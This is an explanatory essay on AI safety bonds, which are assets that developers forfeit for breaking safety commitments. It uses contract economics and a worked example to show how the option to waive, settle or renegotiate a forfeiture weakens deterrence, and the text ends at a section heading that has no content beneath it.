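# Waivable penalties in AI safety bonds, and how to make them renegotiation-proof

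## What is an AI safety bond, and what does it mean to waive its forfeiture?

An AI safety bond is money or another asset that an AI company stands to lose if it breaks a stated safety commitment. Builders post similar bonds to guarantee that they will finish a job, and mining companies post them to guarantee that they will restore the land. AI safety bonds are still mostly a proposal. The reasoning is that a company might drop a promise to test its models when testing becomes inconvenient, but with a bond it would lose the asset by doing so.

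After a breach, whoever has the right to collect the bond may decide to leave some or all of the money with the developer. This decision is a waiver. It often looks sensible in an individual case, perhaps because the breach was small or accidental, or because nobody can now undo the damage. But a developer that expects a waiver has less reason to comply in the first place, so even a very large bond may deter very little.

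### The parties, and one invented bond

A bond needs at least two parties. The developer makes a commitment and can lose the bond by breaching it, which is called forfeiture. The obligee is the party to whom the developer owes the commitment, and it has the right to enforce the forfeiture. The obligee could be a government agency, a large customer, a rival developer or an independent safety organisation.

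A third party usually holds or guarantees the money. An escrow holder, often a bank, keeps the developer's own money in a separate account and pays it out on conditions that the parties have written down. A surety, often an insurer, promises the obligee for a fee that it will pay if the developer defaults, and then tries to recover what it paid from the developer. A surety lets the developer keep using its cash, but the obligee has to rely on the surety's solvency, and the penalty reaches the developer only if the surety recovers its money.

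Suppose a developer signs an agreement with a public safety agency in January and moves $100 million into escrow at a bank. The developer promises not to deploy any new model until an outside evaluator has tested whether the model can carry out serious cyberattacks and has delivered a report. If the developer deploys a model without that evaluation, the $100 million goes to the agency. If three years pass without a breach, the bank returns the money with interest.

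In September the evaluator asks for six more weeks. A competitor is about to launch, and the developer estimates that waiting would cost it $60 million in lost business. The developer launches anyway. The breach is complete on that day, whether or not the model ever harms anyone. The agency sends the bank a notice of breach. The bank confirms that no report had arrived by the launch date and pays the agency. The developer has avoided losing $60 million in business but lost $100 million, so it would have done better to wait.

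These are the bond's written terms, but in practice the last step happens only if someone at the agency sends the notice.

### Waiver, amendment, settlement and release

Now suppose the agency hesitates. The evaluator finishes a few weeks after the launch and finds nothing alarming, and the agency would like the developer's cooperation on the next model. The agency could let the developer off in several ways, and people tend to use the terms for them loosely.

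The agency waives the forfeiture when it decides not to enforce it. It can waive the whole $100 million, or demand $30 million and waive the rest. The developer does not have to agree, and the original terms still apply to its next model.

An amendment is a change to the terms that both parties agree to. They could have agreed in August, before any breach, to move the evaluator's deadline to sixty days after deployment. The September launch would then have broken no promise. They could also make the same change in October and backdate it. A backdated amendment has the same financial effect as a waiver, but it is much easier to present publicly.

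A settlement ends a dispute. The developer might argue that it offered the model to only two hundred customers as a preview, and that a preview is not a deployment. The agency might disagree but doubt that it would win in court, so the two might agree on a payment of $20 million. The agency would then normally sign a release, a document in which it permanently gives up its claim over the September launch. A release can also accompany a waiver. Without a release, an agency that has simply not pursued its claim may still be able to change its mind, depending on the law that governs the agreement.

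Renegotiation means any bargain that replaces the original terms, by any of these routes. The developer may offer the agency a side payment in return for its consent. This can be money or a favour, such as free access to the developer's models for the agency's staff. The effective penalty is what a breach ends up costing the developer. In the settlement above, it is $20 million plus whatever the developer spent on lawyers and favours, rather than the $100 million in the agreement.

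The parties' interests change once the developer has chosen whether to comply. Economists call the period before that choice ex ante and the period after it ex post. In the example, the September launch is the dividing line. Ex ante, the agency wants the developer to believe that the forfeiture will be enforced, and the developer may also want the forfeiture to be believable if that wins it a licence or its customers' trust. Ex post, the forfeiture can no longer serve its original purpose of preventing that launch, though it may still deter other developers, or this one next year.

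The developer decides whether to launch based on the penalty it expects to pay. If it expects to lose $100 million, it will forgo a gain of $60 million. If it expects to settle for $20 million, it will launch and come out $40 million ahead. A developer that cares only about its average return will launch even without being sure of leniency, as long as it puts the chance of a complete waiver above 40 per cent, because the expected penalty is then below $60 million. In a year when evaluation is quick and no competitor is pressing, the developer would probably have run the tests without a bond. The bond changes behaviour only in cases like the September one, when keeping the commitment hurts the developer, and those are also the cases in which it will plead hardest for relief.

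### The bond as a hostage

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why anyone would volunteer for such an arrangement by arguing that the power to constrain somebody else may depend on the power to bind oneself. Companies, he pointed out, have a legal "right" to be sued, and without it they would struggle to borrow money. Parties who could not make a binding promise in words needed some other security, and he recalled in a footnote that people once exchanged hostages for this purpose. A ruler whose son lived at a neighbour's court would think twice before attacking, and a safety bond uses money as security in the same way.

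Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to commerce. He distinguished credible commitments, which parties make to support an alliance or an exchange, from credible threats, which belong to conflict and rivalry. A safety bond seems to involve both. The developer commits to running the evaluation, and the agency's threat to collect the bond makes that commitment credible.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) gives the exact condition under which a hostage works. It surveys research that treats posting a hostage and pledging a bond as the same act. Raub starts from a game with two players, in which a trustor decides whether to rely on a trustee. If she does not, each gets a modest payoff. If she does and he honours her trust, both do better, and his payoff is R. But he can also abuse her trust and take a larger payoff, T, which leaves her worse off than if she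 had not relied on him. She can foresee this, so she declines, and both miss the better outcome.

The trustee can first post a hostage that is worth K to him and that he loses if he abuses her trust. Raub shows that if K is greater than the temptation, T − R, he will post the hostage, she will rely on him and he will behave. In the invented bond, the temptation is $60 million and the hostage is worth $100 million, so the condition holds.

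It holds, however, because the trustee in this game loses the hostage automatically, and the trustor has no move that returns it. Once she can return it, the temptation must be compared with the effective penalty he expects, and a large K does not guarantee that this penalty is large.

Schelling wrote that when a threat fails to deter, both parties have an interest in undoing the commitment, since carrying it out no longer serves its purpose. He thought they may not always manage this, because they may disagree over how to do it, and a threatener who has staked a reputation cannot just walk away. But his practical lesson for drafting was that if the terms leave room for judgment, the threatened party will see beforehand that both sides will later want to use it. The terms of the invented bond leave such room, as the quarrel over previews and deployments shows.

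Schelling also had an example with a cash penalty. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. To get it for less, he makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, warning that he will otherwise sell at $16,000. The third party would collect nothing at that price, so he is better off accepting. Schelling concluded that a contractual penalty is usually a "transfer cost" and not a "real cost". It moves money from one person to another, and if everyone involved can reach each other, they can agree to move it differently. He thought betting with many people might help, because bringing them all into the negotiation could be too expensive.

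The $100 million is a transfer in this sense, unlike the ruler's son. A neighbour who harms the boy gains nothing and starts a blood feud, whereas an agency that collects the bond gets $100 million. Raub, following Williamson's later work, distinguishes the hostage's value to the party that gives it, which binds that party to the agreement, from its value to the party that holds it, which provides compensation. The experiments that Raub cites found that compensation strongly affects trust and cooperation. It should also give the holder some reason not to waive the forfeiture. The drawback is what Williamson called the expropriation hazard. A holder who profits from a forfeiture may be tempted to claim a breach where there was none, and a developer that fears this will be reluctant to post a large bond.

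### Three proposals for AI

In some financial proposals for AI safety, "bond" instead means a loan that investors make in return for interest. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds, modelled on the bonds insurers use to pass on hurricane and earthquake risk. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a yearly coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors bear the loss. The article roughly estimates that the coupon would be 10 to 14 per cent of the sum invested, and that five large developers paying about $10 million a year each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million.

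A catastrophe bond is insurance that pays out when harm occurs, whereas a safety bond penalizes a breach. The hypothetical developer that launched without its evaluation would forfeit a safety bond even if the model turned out to be harmless, but a catastrophe bond would pay nothing. If the developer had run every test and disaster had followed anyway, it would keep its safety bond and the catastrophe bond would pay out. The developer would not lose the money paid out, because that money belongs to investors.

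The catastrophe bond puts some pressure on the developer through its price. AI Frontiers proposes tying part of the coupon to an independent index of each company's safety practices, so that a company that skipped its evaluations would pay more. How much more is not yet known. If a bad score raised the coupon from 10 to 14 per cent on a fund of $100 million, the extra cost would be $4 million a year, much less than the $60 million the hypothetical developer stood to gain by launching early.

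AI risk bonds work in much the same way. The developer issues the bond and defines the bad outcome that triggers a payout. Independent auditors rate the developer's risk management, and investors demand a higher return if the definition looks evasive or the system looks dangerous. If that outcome occurs, the investors' money goes from escrow to the victims.

Neither plan deals with waiver, but this is a less serious omission than it may seem. After a catastrophe, the victims want to be paid and the developer wants somebody else to pay them, so the likely dispute is with investors over whether the trigger has occurred. That problem has little to do with an enforcer waiving an offender's penalty.

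Fine-insured bounties come closer to a safety bond, since they do punish conduct. The economist Robin Hanson devised them as a general system of criminal law in which fines replace nearly all other official punishment, everybody carries insurance against fines, and private bounty hunters bring the cases. *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, applies the system to AI development. Its example is a $1,000 fine on anyone in Arkansas who tries to advance AI, paid directly to whoever turned the offender in. Insurers would charge more to cover a person with a history of buying the specialised chips that AI needs. The post calls itself a "hare-brained scheme" and does not discuss waiver, but it mentions a related loophole in which offenders report themselves and so pay the fine to themselves.

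Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* discusses the larger problem for crime in general. He expects the fine to exceed the bounty, because the fine has to cover both the harm of the crime and what hunters spend on pursuing it. A hunter who wins in court then receives much less than the offender's insurer loses, so both would prefer a private deal in which the insurer pays the hunter to keep quiet. *The Catches*, a page on Extinction Bounties, a site that advocates the scheme, gives an example in which a laboratory that has secretly trained a dangerous model faces a $50 million fine. The hunter would receive $10 million of that fine, and the laboratory offers the hunter $15 million for silence.

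Hanson lists some obstacles to such deals. Another hunter may find the same evidence, the first may be bluffing, and a blackmailer can always come back for more, so payments have to be spread over time. He does not think these obstacles are enough where the fine is several times the bounty. In those cases he would ban the deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. He accepts that hunters could then no longer warn an insurer about a crime its client had not yet committed.

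A bounty hunter who takes money to stay silent differs from an obligee who grants a waiver. The hunter's deal is secret and cheats the state of its share of the fine, whereas the agency in the invented bond could waive the forfeiture openly and, as a rule, lawfully. The hunter also profits, giving up a $10 million bounty to get $15 million. The agency is due the whole $100 million, so there is no gap between fine and bounty from which to pay it for a waiver, and it must have some other reason to grant one.

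## When do both sides gain by waiving the penalty?

A teacher wants her pupils to study, so she announces an exam for Tuesday. They study on Monday. By Tuesday the exam has served its purpose, and the teacher and the pupils would all rather cancel it. But pupils who expect her to cancel have little reason to study. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) uses this example to explain why people may be worse off when they are free to rewrite a contract later.

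The same reasoning undermines a safety bond if four things are true:

1. The breach has already happened, so the forfeiture can no longer prevent it.
2. The developer and the obligee are jointly worse off if the forfeiture goes ahead.
3. The two of them can make a deal.
4. The developer foresees the deal before it decides whether to comply.

The second premise deserves the most suspicion, because for a plain cash penalty it can simply be false.

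The teacher is tempted to cancel the exam every time, because pupils who have studied still have to sit it. With a bond, the obligee is tempted to waive the penalty only after a developer has breached, and a bond that works never reaches forfeiture.

Dewatripont and Maskin argue that if a contract could provide for every event, the freedom to change it later could never help the parties, because they could have written any useful change into the original terms. Real agreements leave gaps, so a later change can benefit both sides. In the invented bond, for example, if a flood closed the evaluator's offices for two months, the agency and the developer might both be glad to move the deadline. A waiver is harmful when the developer can count on it while still deciding how to act.

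### The breach has already happened

Dewatripont and Maskin argue that parties may come to want different terms because they have learned something new or because one of them has made an irreversible decision. Both reasons apply to the September launch in the hypothetical bond. The late evaluation has found nothing alarming, and the model is already out.

Their bank loan example is closer to a safety bond than the exam is. A lender cannot tell good projects from bad ones, and each project needs one dollar per period. Good projects return more than a dollar after one period. Bad ones return nothing after one period and between one and two dollars after two. A bad project that returns $1.50 costs $2 in total, so nobody should fund it. But once the first dollar is spent, lending a second brings back $1.50, so a lender that has the money will do it. Entrepreneurs with bad projects know this and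 apply for loans, so the lender ends up refinancing the projects it wanted to keep out.

The premise is weaker when a breach continues over time. Suppose the developer could still take its model offline until the evaluator reports, and forfeited $2 million of its bond for each day it left the model online. Tomorrow's $2 million would still influence what the developer does tomorrow, so the agency would have a good reason not to waive it. But after three weeks, the agency might well forgive the $42 million already due if the developer took the model down that afternoon.

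### Does anyone lose when the developer pays?

Forfeiting $100 million to an agency that values the money leaves the two parties together no poorer, as Schelling's term "transfer cost" implies. A waiver therefore creates no joint gain by itself, and the developer would have to offer the agency the full $100 million to get it. *Contracting with Third Parties* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) likewise calls a fine "simply a transfer" and contrasts it with punishments that destroy something valuable.

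Both sides can gain from a waiver only if forfeiture would leave the developer and the obligee worse off in total. The money may go to a third party, such as a national treasury or a charity, or the terms may require the asset to be destroyed. The developer may suffer damage beyond the loss of the bond, perhaps because a public forfeiture frightens its customers or lets its banks call in their loans. Or the obligee may have to pay lawyers, use staff time and risk the developer's goodwill to enforce the penalty.

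Punitive damages in American law are a real case in which some of the money goes to somebody else. Courts sometimes order a defendant to pay them on top of compensation, to punish and deter, and some states take a share. In 2010 Oregon was entitled to 60 per cent, according to a court opinion reproduced on the legal site Leagle. A plaintiff who won $10 million in punitive damages would keep $4 million, before paying her lawyer. Any private settlement between $4 million and $10 million would leave both her and the defendant better off, at the state's expense.

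Before Oregon's highest court ruled on settlements reached after a jury had awarded punitive damages, the law firm Horvitz & Levy warned that they might in effect nullify the state's share. In a dispute with the retailer Target, a federal appeals court asked the Oregon court whether the parties needed the state's consent to such a settlement. The court held that they did not, according to FindLaw's *Patton v. Target Corp* (2010). The notes to the statute, *Distribution of punitive damages*, add that the state gets a creditor's rights only once the court has entered judgment, so the two sides could avoid paying the state by settling between verdict and judgment. A law review article, *Uncle Sam and the Partitioning Punitive Problem*, recommends a federal tax on punitive damages instead, because laws that give states a share are so easy to circumvent.

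Oregon has also given up money that was due to the state itself. The German truck maker Man AG won an $850 million verdict against its competitor Freightliner, including $350 million in punitive damages. Oregon had a claim to about $200 million of the punitive damages. Horvitz & Levy's *Oregon Drops Punitive Damages Claim in Order to Save Jobs* (2009) reports that the state settled to save jobs. When a government enforces a penalty against a large employer, some of the harm to the company falls on the government too. An agency holding a bond from one of its country's leading AI developers could be in a similar position.

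### A simple model

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from no published source. It uses five quantities:

- F is the size of the bond.
- w is the share of F that the obligee values, from 0 to 1. If the obligee keeps the money and can spend it freely, w is 1. If the money goes to a treasury and the obligee cares only about its own budget, w is 0.
- d is the developer's extra loss from a forfeiture, on top of F.
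- c is what a forfeiture costs the obligee.
- b is the developer's bargaining strength, from 0 to 1.

If the forfeiture goes ahead, the developer loses F + d and the obligee gains wF − c. The difference between these amounts is what the two of them save by avoiding it:

Gain from waiver = (1 − w)F + d + c

The obligee will want at least wF − c in return for a waiver, and the developer will pay at most F + d. They settle somewhere between, and b determines where. A developer with b = 1 pays the minimum and keeps the whole gain, while one with b = 0 pays the maximum:

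Effective penalty = b(wF − c) + (1 − b)(F + d)

Suppose that F is $100 million, d is $20 million, c is $5 million and b is 0.8. If the agency keeps the money, the gain from waiver is only d + c = $25 million. The agency would accept no less than F − c = $95 million, the developer would pay up to F + d = $120 million, and they settle at 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 120 = $100 million. They renegotiate because the developer wants to avoid its extra loss and the agency wants to avoid its costs, but the developer still pays as much as the original penalty. A joint gain from waiver does not weaken a bond if the obligee can sell the waiver at a high enough price.

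Now suppose the money goes to the treasury and the agency places no value on it. The gain from waiver rises to $125 million. The agency would lose $5 million by letting the forfeiture happen, so its bargaining position is weak, and the two sides settle at 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 120 = $20 million, although the contract still specifies $100 million.

Even that $20 million depends on what happens if the agency does nothing. Under forfeiture by default, the bank pays the treasury on a fixed date unless the agency signs a waiver, so the developer will pay for the signature. Under forfeiture on claim, the bank pays only if the agency sends it a notice. If claiming would cost the agency $5 million and bring it nothing, it has no reason to send the notice, except perhaps to protect its reputation. The developer knows this and offers nothing, so the effective penalty is zero. The invented bond works on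 claim, so it would not deter the developer if the agency had to hand the money over. If the agency keeps the money, it gains $95 million by claiming, and the penalty is the same under either rule.

The table compares these outcomes with the $60 million that the developer gains by launching early. The last two columns show the developer's average net gain or loss from a breach.

| Arrangement | Effective penalty ($ million) | Result of a breach, certain detection | Result of a breach, 50% detection |
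|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can waive or settle | 120 | −60 | 0 |
| Agency keeps the money (w = 1) | 100 | −40 | +10 |
| Treasury gets the money (w = 0), forfeiture by default | 20 | +40 | +50 |
| Treasury gets the money (w = 0), forfeiture on claim | 0 | +60 | +60 |

If the agency is sure to detect a breach, the bond deters the developer only when the agency keeps the money. More exactly, the effective penalty in this example is 20 + 80w, so the bond works only if the agency values more than half of the forfeited money. If the agency detects only half of all breaches, none of the arrangements deters the developer, though a bond that nobody could waive would leave it indifferent between breaching and complying.

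A bigger bond helps in some cases. If the agency keeps the money, the bond has to exceed $60 million if detection is certain, or $120 million if the chance of detection is 50 per cent. If the money goes to the treasury by default, those thresholds rise to $300 million and $600 million. If the treasury gets the money only if the agency claims it, no bond is big enough, because the agency has no more reason to claim a billion dollars for the treasury than a hundred million.

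The developer's extra loss is fairly harmless because, although it makes a settlement more likely, it also makes the developer willing to pay more for one. If the agency keeps the money and d rises from $20 million to $70 million, the effective penalty rises to $110 million. The agency's own costs lower the effective penalty. If c rises from $5 million to $55 million and d stays at $20 million, the effective penalty falls to $60 million, and the developer no longer loses anything by breaching. A regulator that depends on the developer for information, or for access to its next model, may easily have costs that high.

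In the model, the agency values a side payment in full even when it does not value the forfeited money. This assumption is reasonable if the developer can offer something the agency can use itself, such as free access to its models. If the agency has to hand over settlements too and may not accept favours, the developer has nothing to offer it. An agency that cares only about its budget would then waive the penalty without a side payment to save $5 million.

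### Can they make a deal?

Dewatripont and Maskin acknowledge that they assume people renegotiate whenever they can gain by it. Courts do not normally stop them. But a deal can fail because too many people have to sign it, because the bank has already paid, or because the two sides disagree about how strong the case is.

*Found Money?* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2000) models this last obstacle for punitive damages. In one version of the model, the defendant knows how likely a court is to find it grossly negligent, but the plaintiff does not. The defendant makes one offer, and the plaintiff either accepts it or goes to trial. If she accepted every low offer, defendants who were likely to be found grossly negligent would make low offers too. She therefore has to reject some of them, even though a trial costs the defendant money that the two could have shared.

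Leaving compensation aside, the defendant's offer equals the punitive award multiplied by the chance that the court will impose it and by the share the plaintiff would keep. Suppose a trial would cost the defendant $1 million in court costs and carry an even chance of a $10 million punitive award. If the plaintiff would keep 80 per cent of the award, the offer is $4 million, and by the formula for her response she rejects it about 80 per cent of the time. If she would keep only 40 per cent, the offer falls to $2 million and she rejects it about 31 per cent of the time. The defendant's average cost, including trials, falls from $5.6 million to $3.2 million.

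Disagreement therefore preserves some of the penalty, but less of it as more of the money goes to somebody else. Daughety and Reinganum conclude that defendants will take less care unless trial awards rise to compensate. For a safety bond, difficult bargaining is thus a poor substitute for an obligee that wants the money.

The parties could also try to make renegotiation expensive for themselves. Dewatripont and Maskin consider an agreement in which the parties must pay an outsider a large sum if they ever renegotiate. But the parties can bribe the outsider to let them do so, unless it has a reputation for incorruptibility that it would not want to lose.

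If the agency has no reason to claim the bond, it can let the developer off without negotiating, so it does not matter whether both sides would gain from a waiver.

### Does the developer see it coming?

A developer seldom knows exactly what a breach would cost it, but it may have a rough idea of the odds of a waiver. If λ is the probability of a complete waiver, and the developer otherwise loses only the bond, F, the bond deters it as much as a certain penalty of (1 − λ)F. If the obligee waives four forfeitures in five, a $100 million bond deters as much as a certain penalty of $20 million, the same figure as the settlement with the agency that had to pass the money on. Weak detection lowers the expected penalty further. If the agency detects half of all breaches and waives half of the resulting forfeitures, the expected penalty on the same bond is $25 million.

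People who foresee weak enforcement may also write different contracts. *The Screening Cost of Liquidity* (Sun, 2026) studies a buyer that pays a supplier partly in advance and partly later, depending on results. The later payment helps the buyer tell good suppliers from bad ones, but a supplier cannot borrow against it. When credit is moderately expensive and enforcement is reliable, the best contract in Sun's numerical example advances about 27 per cent of the cash the supplier needs to start work. If the buyer instead escapes the later payment with probability λ, the best contract pays more in advance as λ rises, and pays everything in advance at λ = 1.

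This λ is the chance that a party escapes its own debt. In a waiver, one party lets another off, so the result applies only by analogy. The analogy suggests relying less on a forfeiture after the launch and more on what the developer does or pays before it. For example, the developer could pay the evaluator a nonrefundable fee in January, so that it would save nothing on the fee by skipping the evaluation in September. But a drawback of Sun's advance is that good and bad suppliers get the same amount. A developer that has already paid a nonrefundable fee also has no further financial reason to wait for the report, and in the invented case the $60 million cost came from the six-week wait.

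An obligee may be firmer than the developer thinks. In *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless*, Li (2026) finds that such firmness does not help when the other side cannot see it. In the example, a company borrows from an investor and may refuse to repay, in which case a court gives the investor whatever assets the company has. A company with assets of 0.75, in the model's units, can credibly offer 50 per cent interest, and the investor lends it 0.5. A company with assets of 0.24 can credibly offer only 20 per cent, and borrows 0.2. If the investor cannot see the assets, both companies borrow 0.2 at 20 per cent. The richer company would be more reliable at the higher rate, but the poorer one would copy any offer that showed this and then default.

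Li proves the result for a much wider class of contracts, under a standard restriction on what people may infer from an unexpected offer. He also concludes that disclosing information beforehand helps only if it rules out the worst case. The analogy with a bond is again loose, since Li's company breaks a promise to pay, while a lenient obligee fails to carry out a threat. His result also depends on the terms being proposed by the party whose firmness is hidden, so that a weaker party can copy a firmer one's offer. If a statute fixes the terms of the bond, the developer has no offer to interpret and will probably rely on its prior estimate of how likely the agency is to be strict. Still, a strict agency should not assume that developers will recognise it as strict.

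A developer's failure to foresee a waiver can also help the obligee. A developer that wrongly believes it will lose the bond complies, so the obligee's private willingness to waive does no harm until somebody tests it. This deterrence is fragile because one public waiver could correct every developer's mistake at once.

### The drawback of paying the obligee

Letting the obligee keep the money would remedy this, but it would also bring back Williamson's expropriation hazard, the temptation to claim a breach where there was none. If a claim costs the agency $5 million whether or not it succeeds, the agency profits on average from any claim with more than a 5 per cent chance of success. Its chance would easily exceed that in the dispute over whether a preview for two hundred customers counts as a deployment. If the agency has a 10 per cent chance of winning, it expects to gain $5 million by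 pursuing the claim and the developer expects to lose $12 million, so the developer might settle for an amount in between even if it had broken no promise.

Reducing the agency's share helps little. If the agency kept half the money, it would still profit from any claim with more than a 10 per cent chance of success, while the effective penalty for a real breach would fall from $100 million to $60 million. Daughety and Reinganum find that taking part of a plaintiff's award can encourage weak cases. Plaintiffs settle more readily, so their lawyers spend less on each case and can afford to take weaker ones.

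Charging the agency for failed claims works better in the model. If the agency kept all the money but had to pay the developer $20 million whenever it lost, it would need about a 21 per cent chance of success to make a claim worthwhile. An agency with clear proof of a breach would risk almost nothing under this rule, but one with good but incomplete evidence might hesitate, and some real breaches would go unpunished.

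Daughety and Reinganum also discuss earlier work by Polinsky and Che, who proposed separating what the defendant pays from what the plaintiff receives. The best award for the plaintiff may be lower than the defendant's payment, with the state taking the rest, or higher, with the state making up the difference. For a safety bond, a lower award recreates the problem of money going to somebody else, while a higher one removes the gain from waiver. If the state added $25 million to the agency's $100 million, a forfeiture would bring the agency $120 million after its costs. The developer would lose the same amount, so no waiver could make both of them better off. The agency would also have more reason to allege a breach, because any claim with more than a 4 per cent chance of success would be worth pursuing.

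## What did Hart and Moore show about contracts the parties can rescind?

An agency can profit from a weak claim only because a court cannot always tell whether a breach took place. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, the economists Oliver Hart and John Moore (1988) study an extreme version of this problem, in which the two parties know everything relevant to their deal and a court can check almost none of it. People can rarely write a contract for every contingency, so Hart and Moore ask how far the parties can fill the gaps by agreeing in advance on a way to revise the price. They find that the parties' freedom to rescind the contract and negotiate a new one severely limits the revisions they can arrange.

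### The model

A buyer and a seller plan to trade one item at a later date. Events run in this order:

1. They sign a contract under which the buyer pays p₁ if they trade and p₀ if they do not.
2. Each makes an investment that a court cannot measure. The buyer's investment tends to raise v, the item's value to the buyer. The seller's tends to lower c, the seller's cost of supplying it.
3. Both learn v and c, which also depend on luck. A court cannot verify either number.
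4. They may offer each other new prices.
5. They trade if both are willing. A court can see whether they traded and what the buyer paid, but if they did not trade, it cannot tell who refused.

The last point prevents the contract from fining whoever walks away, since each would blame the other.

The difference between the two prices, k = p₁ − p₀, is the extra amount the buyer pays if the parties trade. At the original prices, the buyer wants to trade if v is at least k, and the seller wants to trade if k is at least c. The table shows the four possible results for a contract with p₀ = $10 million and p₁ = $60 million, so k is $50 million. The values and costs are invented, and the gains exclude what each side spent on its investment.

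| Case | v | c | Buyer pays | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade is not worthwhile (v < c) | 80 | 90 | p₀ = 10, no trade | −10 | 10 |
| Both are willing (v ≥ k ≥ c) | 80 | 30 | p₁ = 60 | 20 | 30 |
| The seller is unwilling (v ≥ c > k) | 80 | 65 | p₀ + c = 75 | 5 | 10 |
| The buyer is unwilling (k > v ≥ c) | 40 | 30 | p₀ + v = 50 | −10 | 20 |

When both parties are willing to trade, the original price stands. The buyer might threaten to refuse the item unless the seller lowered the price, but refusing would turn the buyer's gain of $20 million into a loss of $10 million, so the seller has no reason to believe the threat.

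When supplying the item costs $65 million, the seller would lose $5 million by trading at the original price and gain $10 million by refusing. The trade is still worth $15 million to the two of them together, so the buyer raises its offer to $75 million, which gives the seller the same $10 million it would get by refusing. The seller can't hold out for more because the buyer can wait until the last moment to make this offer, when the seller has nothing to gain by turning it down. Likewise, when the item is worth only $40 million to the buyer, the seller cuts the price just enough to make the buyer willing to trade.

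Suppose the parties had wanted the seller to receive $78 million whenever its cost was $65 million. A court does not know the cost, so the price would have to depend on the parties' reports. They could try to keep the reports honest by agreeing to cancel the trade if the reports conflicted. But cancelling would waste $15 million, and once a conflict arose they would both rather rescind the contract and trade.

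### Why both sides invest too little

Suppose the seller could spend money to cut its cost from $65 million to $61 million. The renegotiated price, p₀ + c, would fall from $75 million to $71 million, and the buyer would get the whole saving. When the buyer is the unwilling party, the price is p₀ + v, so any increase in the item's value goes to the seller. Each side keeps the full benefit of its own investment only if the original price is unchanged or the other side is the unwilling one.

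Suppose the four cases in the table, from top to bottom, have probabilities of 10, 50, 25 and 15 per cent. An investment that cuts the seller's cost by $4 million saves money whenever the parties trade, which happens 90 per cent of the time, so it is worth $3.6 million to the two together. The seller keeps the saving only 65 per cent of the time, so the investment is worth $2.6 million to the seller. If the investment costs $3 million, the seller will not make it, even though it would make the two better off overall.

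Setting k at $70 million instead would make the seller willing in every case where trade is worthwhile, so the seller would keep all its savings. But the buyer would still be unwilling when the item was worth $40 million, and would still get no benefit from raising its value in that case. No single k can protect both investments here, because it would have to be at least $65 million in the third case and at most $40 million in the fourth. If one k lay between cost and value whenever trade was worthwhile, the original price would always hold and both would invest efficiently.

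The underinvestment also depends on the court's inability to tell which party refused to trade. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, kept the rest of the model but let the court verify whether the seller had delivered. They found that a simple option contract was then enough for efficient investment and trade, even if the court could not verify value, cost or investment. The contract lets the seller decide whether to deliver and makes the payment depend on that decision.

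### Punishments that waste value

Maskin and Moore (1999), in *Implementation and Renegotiation*, ask more generally which outcomes a contract can bring about if the parties will renegotiate anything inefficient. An outcome is inefficient if some alternative would make at least one party better off and neither worse off. Economists had often designed contracts that kept people honest by threatening a very bad result for everyone if anyone deviated. Maskin and Moore point out that the parties would renegotiate such a result once they faced it, and that a party who foresees this may not be deterred.

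They assume that both parties can predict the new bargain, that it leaves no joint gains unused, and that neither party ends up worse off than under the original terms. An efficient outcome will therefore stand, because any change would hurt one of the parties. A fine that one party pays to the other is efficient if collecting it costs nothing, but burning the same amount of money is inefficient.

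Their main example is closer to safety work than Hart and Moore's, because the investment benefits the other party. A seller can spend $40 million to raise an item's value to the buyer from $40 million to $100 million (the figures are invented, but satisfy their conditions). The investment is worth making because it adds $60 million in value. The contract sets a price of $99 million and lets the buyer refuse the item and pay nothing. The buyer is supposed to accept only an item worth $100 million, so the seller has to invest to be paid.

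But the buyer can refuse the good item too, and then renegotiate. If they split the gain equally, the buyer gets it for $50 million. Without the investment, they would have settled on $20 million. Investing therefore raises the price by $30 million but costs the seller $40 million, so the seller does not invest. Maskin and Moore prove that no other contract would do better if neither party minds risk and they split gains equally. The seller can never recover more than fifty cents for each dollar of benefit to the buyer.

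Che and Hausch (1999), in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about investments that directly benefit the other party. If the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate, a contract is no better than negotiating from scratch afterwards. This is discouraging for safety commitments, since much of the benefit of a developer's safety work goes to other people.

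These results depend on contested assumptions about bargaining. In the last example, the buyer improves its position by turning down an item worth more than the price, a threat that the seller in Hart and Moore's model could safely ignore. *Buyer-Option Contracts Restored* argues for a different way of modelling such threats, under which giving the buyer an option is enough for an efficient result. In *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz (2011) report a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. The investments in the experiment benefited the other party, a case in which the standard theory predicts that a contract is useless, but option contracts still improved investment significantly. People in a laboratory may bargain less ruthlessly than a company's lawyers, but the experiment is a reason not to take "no value" literally.

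Maskin and Moore also give two ways around their result. One applies if the parties dislike risk, in which case the contract can punish them with a lottery over how much one pays the other. A machine has to draw the lottery immediately, before the parties can agree to cancel it, and Maskin and Moore disagree with each other about whether this is practical.

The other way is to bring in a third party who receives money. In the example, the seller reports whether the item is worth $100 million or $40 million. If the seller reports $40 million, they trade at that price. If the seller reports $100 million, the buyer can either pay $100 million or challenge the report. A challenge cancels the trade and requires the buyer to pay, say, $65 million to the third party, after which the buyer and seller can negotiate a new deal.

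A buyer who challenged a truthful report would gain $50 million from bargaining but lose $65 million, a net loss of $15 million, so the buyer does better to pay the $100 million and break even. If the report were false, paying would cost the buyer $60 million more than the item was worth, while challenging would cost only $45 million, the $65 million less a $20 million gain from bargaining. The buyer would therefore challenge a false report, so the seller has no reason to make one. The seller earns $100 million by investing and $40 million by not investing, and the $60 million difference justifies the $40 million cost of investing.

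The third party doesn't need to know anything about the item, but the other two must not be able to sign away its money without its consent. In the earlier example, the agency could sign away the treasury's money. Even a third party whose consent is necessary might collude with one side, a problem that Hart and Moore raised in 1988 and discussed again in 1999.

### What carries over to a safety bond

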